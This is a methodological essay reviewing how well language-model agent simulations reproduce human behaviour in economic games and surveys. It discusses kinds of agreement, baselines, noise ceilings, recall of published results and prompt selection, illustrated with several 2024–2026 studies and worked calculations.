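In their leader experiment, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.915 between agents' and people's average contributions across the six conditions, although the agents varied far less than people did. A simulation can match people closely on one measure and poorly on another, so a claim of agreement is hard to interpret unless researchers say which measure they used.

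### Five kinds of agreement

| Kind of agreement | What has to match | A common measure |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of effects | Whether a change in the experiment raises or lowers contributions | Share of effects with the same sign |
| Correlation of condition means | Which conditions have higher averages, and how far apart they are relative to one another | Pearson correlation, from −1 to 1 |
| Level | The averages themselves | Average gap between condition means, in tokens |
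| Spread between individuals | How much participants in the same condition differ | Ratio of standard deviations |
| Decision rule | How each participant's move depends on what that participant has seen | Average gap between tables of conditional contributions |

A small invented data set shows how a simulation can pass one test and fail the next. Two people, and two agents in each of four simulations, state how many tokens they would give if a leader gave 2, 5 or 8.

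| | First player gives | Second player gives | Average | First test failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 4, 10 | 1, 2, 5 | – |
| Simulation A | 2, 8, 4 | 2, 8, 4 | 2, 8, 4 | Correlation |
| Simulation B | 5, 6, 9 | 5, 6, 9 | 5, 6, 9 | Level |
| Simulation C | 1, 2, 5 | 1, 2, 5 | 1, 2, 5 | Spread |
| Simulation D | 0, 4, 0 | 2, 0, 10 | 1, 2, 5 | Decision rule |

In simulation A, agents give more when the leader gives 8 than when the leader gives 2, as people do. But they give most when the leader gives 5, so the correlation with the human averages is only 0.05. Simulation B's averages correlate perfectly with the human averages, although its agents give 4 tokens more than people do in every condition. Simulation C matches every human average, but its two agents are identical and neither behaves like either person.

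Simulation D's error is the hardest to detect. In each condition, one agent gives nothing and the other gives exactly what the second person gives, so the averages and the spread match the human results. But the agents switch roles between conditions, so neither behaves consistently as a free rider or a conditional cooperator, as the two people do. An experimenter can detect this only by observing the same player in several conditions. Each of Wang and colleagues' followers saw only one of the six conditions, so their design allows a comparison of average responses but not of individual decision rules.

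Researchers often stop at the first or second kind. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews how researchers have compared language models with people. In the largest comparison of direction and significance, covering 156 published studies, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant among people, and a model that produces significant results for almost every effect will reproduce most of the real ones.

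A simulation can be useful even when it fails the later kinds of agreement. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, had GPT-4.1 predict the answers to 22 new questions in a survey of Baltimore residents. The model ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71, but it was sometimes far off on individual questions. For example, it predicted that residents would walk a few times a week, when their typical answer was a few times in the past month. Simulated answers also varied less than real ones, with an average variance of 0.06 against 0.10, and the model did not reliably predict which questions would divide people most. A survey designer could use these predictions to learn which questions will get high answers, but not how much people will disagree.

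### What a correlation of 0.915 shows

Wang and colleagues' simulation contains 1,800 decisions, but the correlation uses only six pairs of averages. A standard way to estimate its uncertainty is Fisher's method, which converts the correlation to a scale on which the errors are roughly normal:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = 1.557

The standard error on this scale is 1 / √(6 − 3) = 0.577. The 95% interval for z therefore runs from 0.426 to 2.689, which converts back to correlations from about 0.40 to 0.99. This interval is only a rough guide, because the method assumes that the six conditions are a random sample of all possible conditions, and they were not. Running more agents would not make it narrower, because there would still be six conditions.

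A high correlation is also easy to get in this experiment. Consider a rule that copies the leader's contribution and ignores whether the leader chose it. Its correlation with the human averages depends on how much of the variation between conditions comes from the leader's amount:

r = b₁s₁ / √((b₁s₁)² + (b₂s₂)²)

Here b₁ and b₂ are the human coefficients for the leader's amount (0.491) and an imposed gift (0.251), and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of these two causes across the six conditions. If the coefficients are standardised, both standard deviations are 1 and the correlation is 0.89. If the coefficients are in tokens, s₁ is 2.45 and s₂ is 0.5, and the correlation is 0.99.

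This calculation assumes that each condition had the same number of people, that the human averages contain no sampling noise, and that imposing the gift had the same effect at every amount. The last assumption is not quite right, since the effect was larger at 5 and 8 tokens than at 2. The last row of the table uses the reported 0.915 to drop the last two assumptions for people, which is valid if the effects are additive for agents.

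| Correlation with the human averages | Standardised coefficients | Coefficients in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Copying rule | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Agents, as expected from their coefficients | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Agents with the effect of an imposed gift reversed | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Copying rule, if the agents' correlation is 0.915 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

The agents therefore did about 0.05 better than the copying rule if the coefficients are standardised, and no better if they are in tokens. The third row shows that the correlation can miss small effects. Agents that gave less after an imposed gift, the opposite of what people did, would still have had a correlation of at least 0.82. The leader's amount dominates the averages so much that the correlation hardly tests the new part of the experiment.

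If a follower's contribution rises linearly with the leader's, it has the same correlation with the human results as exact copying, even if the follower adds only a hundredth of a token for each token the leader gives. Wang and colleagues could have distinguished between these rules by reporting the average gap in tokens between agents and people, alongside the same figure for the copying rule.

### Why a simple baseline matters

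The copying rule is a baseline, a simple prediction that a simulation should have to beat. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) examined an even simpler baseline, which always predicts that an experimental treatment has no effect.

Shao and colleagues tested GPT-4's predictions for 70 American survey experiments. From 51 of these experiments, they took 156 comparisons between groups for which the original researchers had a hypothesis. GPT-4 appeared to do well by the usual measure, with a correlation of 0.81 between predicted and observed effects. They then applied an equivalence test, which a prediction passes if the 90% interval for its error lies entirely within a chosen margin, in this case 0.2 standard deviations.

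GPT-4 passed on 58 of the 156 comparisons, or 37%. The prediction of no effect passed on 72, or 46%. Many of the human effects were small, so predicting zero was often close enough. Of GPT-4's 58 passes, 42 were on comparisons where predicting zero also passed.

The other 16 passes are better evidence that GPT-4's predictions contained information about the experiments. A simulation that was as noisy as GPT-4 but did not respond to the treatments would have passed, on average, only 1.6 times where a prediction of zero effect failed. But the number of passes was a poor way to detect this information.

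Shao and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5.5 play the participants in two experiments that told people how many others support action on climate change. The simulation passed three of four equivalence tests on people's intentions to speak up about the subject, while a prediction of zero effect passed all four. In one of the experiments, the message barely changed people's intentions but clearly changed what they thought others believed, by 0.351 standard deviations. It changed these beliefs by only 0.065 in the simulated participants, about a fifth as much, so the close match on intentions had hidden a weak response to the message.

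Some simulations clearly beat their baselines. Bafna and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with two statistical predictions based on the previous year's survey. GPT-4.1 achieved a rank correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.22 and 0.19 for the statistical predictions. *General Social Agents* (2025) reports a tougher comparison on a random sample of 1,500 new games. Agents built using human data from related games predicted people's first moves better than game-theoretic equilibria, a model of players who reason only a few steps ahead, and ordinary agents without that data. In a smaller set of games, they also beat the most relevant published human data.

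Published data would also be a natural baseline for the leader experiment. Eisenkopf and Kölpin's regression predicts that followers give 2.2, 4.3 and 6.3 tokens when the leader gives 2, 5 and 8, respectively. It comes from repeated games in which leaders chose their contributions, so it may fit other designs less well. But a simulation that predicts contributions no more accurately than this regression adds little to what economists already know about how the leader's contribution affects what followers give.

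### Agents that match the average but not the players

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, published in June 2026 by Ferraz de Arruda and co-authors, takes its human data from a large prisoner's dilemma experiment in which each player had a fixed set of neighbours. In every round, each player chose to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied to all their neighbours. In each pair of neighbours, both players earned 7 units if they both cooperated and nothing if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator earned nothing.

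People played on two networks, a lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each and a network of 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. In control versions, players' neighbours changed every round. Ferraz de Arruda and co-authors gave agents the same networks, payoffs and sequence of changes, and called the two choices "GREEN" and "BROWN" to make the models less likely to recognise a famous game.

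They first ran nine openly available models on the lattice. The models cooperated at very different rates. The version of Llama 4 they tested came closest to the human results, and they used it for the rest of the study. The table shows the average share of rounds in which a player cooperated and the standard deviation of that share across players.

| Network | People, average | Agents, average | People, spread | Agents, spread |
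|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 0.368 | 0.291 | 0.170 | 0.069 |
| Uneven network | 0.405 | 0.314 | 0.158 | 0.148 |
| Lattice, changing neighbours | 0.292 | 0.238 | 0.209 | 0.047 |
| Uneven network, changing neighbours | 0.322 | 0.361 | 0.209 | 0.089 |

The agents reproduced the broad course of the human game, in which cooperation fell early and then levelled off, and in which the two fixed networks ended up with similar rates. On the lattice, the agents' cooperation rates correlated with people's at 0.61 across rounds, but changes from one round to the next correlated at only 0.28.

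The agents' spread was much too small in three of the four settings. On the lattice, it was only slightly above 0.064, the spread that identical players would have after 50 rounds if each cooperated at random 29% of the time. The exception was the uneven network with fixed neighbours, possibly because players there have different numbers of neighbours, so even identical agents see different situations throughout the game.

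Ferraz de Arruda and co-authors also used a baseline. They measured the distance between two groups by lining up the players in each from least to most cooperative and averaging the gaps. On the lattice, the distance between the agents and people was 0.101. It was 0.085 for simulated players who all cooperated at random at the average human rate, the only information they took from the human data. These random players were also closer to people than the agents were in two of the other three settings. The comparison is a bit unfair to the agents, because the random players started with the correct average and the distance depends on the average as well as the spread.

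### The decision rules behind the averages

Ferraz de Arruda and co-authors compared decision rules by calculating how likely a player was to cooperate given the share of neighbours who had just cooperated. They did this separately for players who had just cooperated themselves and for those who had just defected. Among people, the relationship was roughly linear in both cases, but the lines differed.

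Agents also responded to their neighbours, but often more steeply than people did and not linearly. On the lattice, agents that had just defected became less likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had cooperated, the reverse of the human pattern. For players who had just cooperated, the typical gap between the agents' and people's probabilities was about 40 percentage points. The average cooperation rate hid these errors because agents cooperated more than people in some situations and less in others.

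Some of the people in the original experiment may have played without a stable strategy, so Ferraz de Arruda and co-authors replaced a share of the agents with players who chose at random, cooperating half of the time. They focused on a share of 20%, but their supplementary results cover shares up to 90%. All the measures in the table are errors on the lattice, so lower values are better.

| Random players | Cooperation rate by round | Distribution of players | Rule after cooperating | Rule after defecting |
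|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.397 | 0.237 |
| 20% | 0.109 | 0.081 | 0.255 | 0.180 |
| 50% | 0.057 | 0.037 | 0.096 | 0.140 |
| 60% | 0.049 | 0.039 | 0.060 | 0.137 |
| 90% | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.035 | 0.181 |

At 20%, three of the four errors fell, and round-to-round changes followed the human data more closely. Ferraz de Arruda and co-authors conclude that noise helps but does not fix the decision rules. The results at higher shares raise more doubt about the simulation, because it fitted the human data best on most measures when half or more of the language-model agents had been removed.

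Agents cooperated 29% of the time and random players 50%, so mixing them brings the average closer to the human rate of 37%. Mixing two kinds of player also increases the spread. These two effects explain part of the improved fit, but they don't show that people chose at random. A simulation can improve on several measures at once for reasons that have little to do with how people decide.

### Choosing the model that fits best

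The match between the main model, Llama 4, and average human cooperation is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ferraz de Arruda and co-authors chose the model for that match. If the cooperation rates of nine models were drawn at random between 0 and 1, there would be about a 78% chance of at least one falling within 0.077 of the human average on the lattice, as Llama 4's did.

The other networks are a fairer test because they were not used to make the choice. The gap between agents and people on those networks was 0.04 to 0.09, so the match carried over to some extent. But human cooperation differed little between networks, so a model that was close on one was likely to be fairly close on the others.

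The failures are more convincing than the successes for the same reason. Even the best of nine models had too little spread and used the wrong decision rules. The second-best, from the Qwen family, also had too little spread, and changing the temperature made no real difference.

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by using one set of human data to choose a model and another to test it. They should also report how many models and prompts they tried. Wang and colleagues don't report this.

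### Same instructions and real payment

A parallel human experiment needs instructions that match the agents' as closely as possible, since small differences in wording can have large effects. In the network study, the prompt contained most of the original instructions, including a description of the screen and a 20-second time limit that was irrelevant to a language model. It also told agents that their neighbours were human, and Ferraz de Arruda and co-authors note that this substantially changed how the agents behaved. If agents and people have different information about the game, their contributions may differ because of that information and not because of how they decide.

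People also need to play for real money, so that giving costs them something. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) meet this and several other requirements in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*. They registered their hypotheses in advance, published their instructions and asked participants to calculate payoffs before deciding. Their 241 participants, recruited through the University of Bonn, played online in groups of four with 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4. They received a fixed €4, plus 10 cents per token if the computer selected that game for payment.

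Atella-Suri and Kube's results also point to a new difficulty for human experiments. They told some participants that nobody in their group was allowed to use AI, and told others that they could not use it themselves but that some group members might.

| | Nobody may use AI | Others may use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, out of 20 | 9.53 | 7.39 |
| Conditional cooperators | 73% | 80% |
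| Free riders | 12% | 13% |
| Contribution participants expected from others | 7.79 | 7.28 |
| Contribution they thought others would find appropriate | 8.64 | 6.61 |

Contributions were 22% lower when others might use AI. Atella-Suri and Kube report 29% because they divide the difference by the lower figure. The evidence is not very strong. The one-sided p-value was 0.042, and an approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.1 to 4.4 tokens.

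The shares of free riders and conditional cooperators did not change significantly, but conditional cooperators matched others' contributions less closely. With controls for age, gender and attitudes, the slope relating their contributions to those of others fell from 0.94 to 0.80. Participants also felt less close to group members who might use AI. They expected only slightly lower contributions from others, so a change in perceived norms may explain more of the drop in slope than a change in expectations.

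Contributions in an online experiment may therefore be lower simply because participants suspect one another of asking a chatbot. If they do ask one, the "human" data will partly come from a language model. Atella-Suri and Kube asked each of two models for advice on the game 100 times. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended giving nothing 95 times. Gemini 3 Fast recommended giving nothing 43 times and everything 54 times. Contributions could rise or fall depending on which chatbot participants used. Experimenters can reduce the problem by running sessions in a laboratory, where they can control what is on the screen, and by telling everyone that nobody has access to AI.

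### Enough people in each condition

Running more agents can't make up for a small human sample. Shao and colleagues show that an independent simulation can pass an equivalence test only if the margin is larger than 1.645 times the standard error of the human effect. For two groups of equal size, a margin of 0.2 standard deviations requires more than about 136 people in each, and a margin of 0.1 requires about 540.

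If all 120 people in the leader experiment were followers and half saw an imposed gift, the smallest usable margin for the effect of imposing the gift would be about 0.30 standard deviations, counting one decision per person. For comparing two single conditions with 20 people each, it would be 0.52, or 1.3 tokens if contributions had a standard deviation of 2.5. Counting three rounds of decisions would reduce these margins somewhat. The sample may be large enough to detect an effect of imposing the gift, but it is too small to show that agents and people respond to it by nearly the same amount.

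Differences in spread are easier to detect. With 20 people in a condition, the standard error of a standard deviation is roughly 16% of its value, so a sample of that size is enough to show that the agents varied too little.

### Predictions fixed beforehand

A simulation can match known results because those results were in the model's training data, or because researchers adjusted the prompt until the output matched. Bafna and colleagues ruled out both by registering the model's prediction for every question on July 8, 2026, before the new survey began. They also registered the prompt, the statistical tests and the thresholds for success. Interviewers then collected answers from 1,161 residents.

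Running agents before human participants helps less if nobody records the predictions in writing. Wang and colleagues ran their agents first, but they don't mention registering the agents' results or the measure of agreement. Researchers who can choose among correlation, agreement in the direction of effects, and average error after seeing the data will usually find a measure that looks good. They also need to set the margin for an equivalence test in advance, and can check then whether a prediction of no effect would pass the test.

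### A noise ceiling

Even a perfect simulation would not have a correlation of 1 with human averages, because those averages contain chance variation. The highest correlation it could expect is the noise ceiling. To estimate it, researchers randomly split the people in each condition into two halves, calculate the averages in each half and correlate them. Each half is smaller than the full sample and therefore noisier, so they apply the Spearman–Brown correction:

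reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

The ceiling on the correlation between simulated and human results is the square root of the human data's reliability. If the two halves of the human data have a correlation of 0.80, the reliability is 1.60 / 1.80 = 0.89 and the ceiling is 0.94. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of how models predict people's judgements of images, extends this to models whose predictions are noisy. The ceiling is then the square root of the product of the human and model reliabilities.

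For Bafna and colleagues' survey, the table gives the correlation between the answers of two random halves of the residents, and between the model's predictions and the answers of one half.

| What the ranking of questions is based on | Half against half | Model against half |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Variance of answers | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| City against county residents | 0.88 | 0.82 |
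| Full-time workers against the unemployed | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Conservatives against liberals | 0.35 | 0.03 |

The model scored 0.51 for employment, nearly as high as the other half of the residents. Its score of 0.71 for average answers is higher but falls much further short of that human benchmark. The poor result for conservatives and liberals is hard to interpret because the two groups differed so little on these questions that even the human ranking was mostly noise.

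If the leader experiment's coefficients are standardised, they give a rough ceiling on the correlation between simulated and human averages. The leader's amount and how the gift came about then explain 0.491² + 0.251² = 30% of the variance in people's contributions. With 20 people per condition and one decision each, chance adds about 0.70 / 20 = 0.035 to the variance of the averages. The reliability is therefore 0.304 / (0.304 + 0.035) = 0.90, and the ceiling is about 0.95. Under the same assumption, a rule that copies the leader and ignores intention has a correlation of about 0.87. All simulations between that rule and a perfect one would fall within a range of about 0.08, and six conditions are far too few to tell them apart.

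## What agreement with human results can establish

In Wang and colleagues' leader experiment, agents and people both gave more when the leader gave more, and both gave more after an imposed gift. It is tempting to conclude that the simulation shows why people follow leaders, or that agents can replace people in the next experiment. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The agents' results match people's in the conditions that researchers tested.
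2. The match would be unlikely unless agents and people responded for the same reasons.
3. The simulation therefore reveals why people respond as they do.
4. It will therefore also predict what people do in conditions that nobody has tested.

Showing that agents predict people's contributions takes different evidence from showing that they share people's motives. A regression on past experiments can predict followers' contributions without any theory of why they contribute. Agents that dislike unequal earnings, as people do, could still predict contributions badly if their dislike is twice as strong as people's.

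Whether simulated results match human ones well enough depends on what the researcher wants to use them for. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 simulations in which language-model agents interact. Fifteen relied only on subjective checks, such as asking people or another language model whether the behaviour seemed believable. Even the more careful comparisons sometimes measured the wrong thing. For example, some researchers studying how social media platforms shape behaviour mainly checked whether the simulated posts read like real ones.

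The leader experiment made a better comparison because it compared the agents' contributions with people's contributions, although the agents varied far less than people did. The human results are also an imperfect standard, since some followers may have misunderstood the payoffs.

How much a match says about people's reasons depends on how often agents with other reasons would also match. By Bayes' rule,

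odds of same reasons after a match = odds before × P(match if same reasons) / P(match if other reasons)

Suppose there is a 50% probability that the agents have the same reasons as people, and that agents with those reasons would match the human results 90% of the time. If agents with other reasons would match 80% of the time, a match raises the probability of shared reasons to only 53%. If they would match 10% of the time, a match raises it to 90%. The leader experiment is closer to the first case, because a rule that only copies the leader correlates with the human averages about as well as the agents do.

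### Recalling a published result

Economists have published experiments on leading by example for decades, so the training text of any large model probably includes the finding that followers give more when leaders do. An agent could reproduce this finding without caring about fairness or expecting anything of other followers. It might still predict the results of new leader experiments well, as an economist who knew the literature might, but its agreement with human results would not be independent evidence of why people follow leaders.

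Recall explains the effect of imposed gifts less easily. In Falk and colleagues' dice experiment, people responded more to gifts that the giver had chosen, so an agent repeating that result would have given more after a generous chosen gift. The agents instead gave slightly more after imposed gifts, as people did in the parallel experiment. This is only weak evidence in the simulation's favour, because an agent that guessed would have had an even chance of getting the direction right, and the effect on agents was very small.

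One way to check for recall is to ask a model to recite the experiment. Gao, Burtch and colleagues did this with the 11–20 game in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024). Each of two players asks for between 11 and 20 shekels and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 extra shekels. Someone who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. A player's choice therefore suggests how many steps ahead they think. Among 108 people in the original experiment, the most common choice was 17.

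Gao and colleagues had eight models play the game 1,000 times each in early 2024. Every model's choices differed significantly from people's, and most models usually asked for 19 or 20. The models could not recite the game's instructions, but they could recite those of better-known games that test the same kind of reasoning. Earlier researchers had found that models reasoned at least as deeply as people in one of those games. This suggests that recall contributed to the earlier successes, but it doesn't prove it, because the games differ in other ways and a model may reproduce a finding without being able to recite the instructions.

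Unpublished results provide a stronger check than published ones because a model can't have recalled them. Sreedhar and colleagues cite a study of 70 social science experiments in which a model's predictions correlated at 0.85 with published results and 0.90 with unpublished ones. The unpublished results may still have resembled effects the model had seen elsewhere.

Sreedhar and colleagues also tested two priming effects, in which a cue influences how people play. Researchers had studied these effects in other games, but not in the public goods game. The agents responded as expected. They were probably not just repeating human results for this game, since there were none, but that also means nobody knows whether people would respond similarly.

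Studies that compare language models with people rarely use new scenarios. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 such studies, only one of which did.

### Different reasons with the same average

Even when recall can't explain a match, agents and people may be acting for different reasons. Larooij and Törnberg note that a simulation can show a set of individual rules is sufficient to produce a pattern, but not that those rules are necessary.

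Human data on two-player games show how easily this can happen. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, use an experiment in which more than 500 visitors to a Barcelona games festival chose whether to cooperate or defect in games with different payoffs. The researchers who ran the experiment sorted the players into five types, and the last column of the table follows from their rules.

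| Type | Share of players | Cooperates if | In a prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envious | 30% | A cooperator earns at least as much as a defecting partner | Never |
| Pessimist | 21% | Cooperating has the better worst case | Never |
| Optimist | 20% | Cooperating has the better best case | Never |
| Trustful | 17% | Always | Always |
| Undefined | 12% | At random | About half the time |

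These rules predict that 17% + 6% = 23% of players cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. A hundred identical agents that each cooperated at random 23% of the time would have the same average cooperation rate, but none would behave like the typical player, who never cooperates.

Tests of whether answers look human can also miss this. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes a comparison across several games in which a language model's answer was, on average, more probable among people than a randomly chosen person's answer. An agent can achieve this by always giving the most common answer. If 60% of people give half their money and 40% give nothing, a random person's answer has an average probability of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. An agent that always gives half scores 0.60, even though it never acts like the 40% who give nothing. In the comparison,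 the models' answers tended to cluster around one value, whereas people's had several distinct peaks.

Researchers can distinguish between the possible explanations by changing the game in ways for which those explanations predict different results. They could use a single follower, show a random number instead of the leader's contribution, or raise the marginal per-capita return (MPCR). If agents and people responded in the same way to all three changes, a shared mechanism would be much more plausible.

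Models have not matched people well when researchers changed the payoffs of other games. Gao and colleagues tested a version of the 11–20 game in which a player who asks for 20 also wins the bonus if the other player asks for 11. People's most common choice moved from 17 to 19, but the choices of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus didn't change.

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, tested ten models, including the more recent GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a share of some money and the other accepts or rejects it. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. In an Indian experiment with stakes from 20 to 20,000 rupees, people offered a smaller share as the stakes rose. Among the models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro showed the same steady decline, and its offers were much lower than people's.

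Five of the ten models did not consistently offer more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, where the other player can't reject the offer. Their fair-looking offers may not have depended on the risk of rejection, which is one of the main reasons people make fair offers.

Agents' explanations aren't enough to establish why they made their choices. Hullman and colleagues cite evidence that models' explanations can leave out parts of the prompt that affected their answers, and Gao and colleagues found that models' stated reasons did not always fit their choices.

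### Prompts that give away the purpose

A short prompt contains few details, so the one the researcher varies may stand out. In the leader experiment, a model could infer that the leader's amount and freedom to choose were the details that mattered, and respond as a reader would expect.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports how often models can make this kind of guess. Six models received the instructions from 576 simulation studies and correctly identified what the study was about in 65.2% of cases. This doesn't show that the guess changed their behaviour, and people in experiments also guess what the researcher wants. But people usually have money at stake, which gives them a reason to ignore the guess.

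A researcher could add equally prominent but irrelevant details to the prompt, such as the leader's seat number. If agents respond as much to the seat number as to whether the gift was imposed, they are probably reacting to whatever the prompt mentions. Another check is to reword the prompt without changing the rules.

Several groups have found that a prompt's wording affects how models play. When Gao and colleagues translated the 11–20 game, GPT-4 reasoned fewer steps ahead in Chinese than in English. When Polachek and colleagues added a sentence asking ten models to decide as a human would, seven made more generous offers, although most of those seven had already offered more than people did. The models seem to have associated "human" with "generous" rather than with how people play. Cera Palatsi and colleagues replaced words such as "opponent" and "cooperate" because they seemed to make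 models respond as if they were playing familiar textbook games.

### Prompts chosen for their fit

A researcher who tries enough prompts can match almost any human result. Benjamin Manning and John Horton demonstrate this in *General Social Agents*, which also uses the 11–20 game. They gave GPT-4o ten prompts, each telling it to always pick a particular number, and mixed the agents in the proportions that best fitted the 108 people's choices. They made a second mixture from prompts that described how many steps ahead a player thinks. They tested both mixtures on two variants of the game that people had also played.

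The table gives the KL divergence, which measures how badly a predicted distribution fits the observed one. A perfect fit scores 0.

| Version of the game | Plain GPT-4o | Told which number to pick | Told how far ahead to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, used to choose the mixtures | 2.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Asking for 20 also wins the bonus against 11 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Every request below 20 pays 17, plus any bonus | 0.93 | 1.26 | 0.15 |

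Agents told which number to pick fitted the original game perfectly but did worse than plain GPT-4o in both variants. Someone who saw only the results for the original game would have chosen the wrong mixture. Likewise, even a perfect match in all six conditions of the leader experiment would be weak evidence if the researchers had adjusted the prompt to get it. Testing the same prompt in a related game with different payoffs would be more informative than running more agents in the original one.

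Gao and colleagues' results are easy to reconcile with Manning and Horton's. In both studies, models without special instructions played the 11–20 game differently from people. Manning and Horton got a better match by supplying a theory of how people think and using human data to decide how many agents should think in each way.

### Predicting new games

Cera Palatsi and colleagues tested three small open models on 121 two-player games from the Barcelona experiment. They compared each model's cooperation rates with people's and with those predicted by the Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only their own choice.

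| Prediction | Correlation with people's cooperation rates | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 18 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.79 | 25 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.78 | 31 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 30 |

Llama clearly matched human results better than the equilibrium prediction did. However, it was the best of three models, and the match depended on how the researchers obtained its answers. When they asked for a one-word choice, its cooperation looked almost random. It matched people well after they refined the prompt by hand, guided the model through the payoffs step by step and used a second model to discard illogical answers.

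Cera Palatsi and colleagues then used Llama to predict cooperation in 320 games with payoffs outside the original range, and publicly registered a plan for testing the predictions on people. They argue that the model can't have memorised results for games that nobody has played. That is right, but they report no human results for the new games, so the predictions could still be wrong. They also argue that models trained on similar text would not differ so much if they were only recalling it. This argument is weaker, because models may recall the same text to different degrees. They themselves say that such predictions show what people are likely to do but not why.

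Manning and Horton have the strongest evidence, because people played their new games. They defined a population of 883,320 games by varying the rules of the 11–20 game, including the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and how players win it. Some games rewarded players for choosing the same number, while others rewarded only the player with the higher one. They drew 1,500 games at random and registered the agents' answers before collecting human data. After exclusions, 4,249 people had played 1,490 games, about three people per game.

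The agents came from the mixture of agents told how far ahead to think, in the same proportions as before. The table shows how much more probability their predictions gave to people's actual choices than other predictions did.

| Compared with | Times more probability, on average | Games in which the agents did better |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4o | 1.54 | 72% |
| Players who think only a few steps ahead (cognitive hierarchy model) | 1.48 | 64% |
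| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 | 62% |
| Equal chance for every number | 1.22 | – |

The last row, which compares the agents with an even guess, is the toughest comparison. The agents beat an even guess by less than they beat the two theories, so both theories must have done worse than an even guess on this measure. The agents' advantage is real, but the theories were easier to beat than one might expect. They scored badly partly because the measure heavily penalises confident predictions that are wrong. Manning and Horton also had no human data on the new games, so they had to set the cognitive hierarchy model's main parameter from earlier research.

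The random draw lets Manning and Horton generalise to all 883,320 games, even if some resemble games in the model's training text. But it does not let them generalise to public goods games, where players don't choose numbers to win a bonus, or to repeated games, where players react to one another.

Researchers could apply the same method to games with leaders. Four group sizes (3 to 6), five MPCRs (0.4 to 0.8), eleven possible gifts and either a chosen or an imposed gift give 4 × 5 × 11 × 2 = 440 versions. Researchers could register the agents' predictions for all 440, then test a random sample of the versions on people. Manning and Horton show that precision depends mainly on the number of games, so testing a few people in each sampled version would be better than testing many people in only six versions.

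They also suggest that success across many games may be evidence for the theory in the prompt. This is more convincing than inferring a mechanism from a single match, since the arbitrary prompts they tested failed when the game changed. But the agents think a certain number of steps ahead because the prompt tells them to. The agents' success therefore supports the theory as a description of people, but doesn't show that a language model without those instructions decides as people do.

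### Substitutes, pilots and corrected predictors

Researchers disagree about how to use a simulation that matches people fairly well. The most ambitious use is to check the agents against people in one setting, then rely on agents alone in similar settings. Supporters point out that this would be cheap and would let researchers study people who are hard to recruit, or use questionnaires too long for human participants to finish.

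Hullman and colleagues object that good average accuracy is not enough. They draw on Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, who set two conditions for using a model's answers in place of human ones. The model must not have trained on the scenarios it is asked about, and its errors must not distort the quantity the researcher wants to estimate.

The second condition matters because errors that average to zero can still reverse the sign of an effect. Suppose that people give 0.25 tokens more after an imposed gift than after a chosen one. If agents predict 0.2 tokens too much after chosen gifts and 0.2 too little after imposed ones, their average error is zero, but they predict that people give 0.15 tokens less after an imposed gift. In a simulation that Hullman and colleagues cite, a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, yet a regression on its labels had a bias of roughly 30%. The regression's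 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

Researchers can check the second condition only by collecting human data in the new setting, and then they no longer need the substitute. Manning and Horton's experiment partly avoids this problem by randomly sampling games from a defined set. The sample gives an estimate of how large the errors are likely to be across the whole set, though not for any particular game. Outside such a set, researchers who trust substitutes can only hope that the match with human results will carry over. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) gives reason to doubt that it will, reporting that people and language models play standard games differently and that the differences persist across new generations of models and new ways of prompting.

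A more cautious approach is to use language-model agents in pilot studies, to help decide what to test on people. Mistakes then waste some time and money but aren't reported as findings about human behaviour. Wang and colleagues' experiment fits this use well, because they went on to test the same conditions on people.

Pilots help only if they separate true hypotheses from false ones. Suppose that 10 of 100 hypotheses are true, and that a simulation finds significant results for 81% of real effects and 83% of absent ones, the highest rates in the comparison of 156 published studies. About 8 of the true hypotheses and 75 of the false ones would pass, so those that passed would be no more likely to be true than the original hundred. Researchers might do better by ranking effects by size. In an earlier study by Manning and co-authors, simulations predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects,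 and both errors were on smaller effects.

Hullman and colleagues favour a third approach for research that aims to confirm a hypothesis: use agents to predict people's answers, then correct the predictions with some human data. One method, prediction-powered inference, estimates an average as

corrected average = human average − λ × (agents' average for the people tested − agents' average for everyone simulated)

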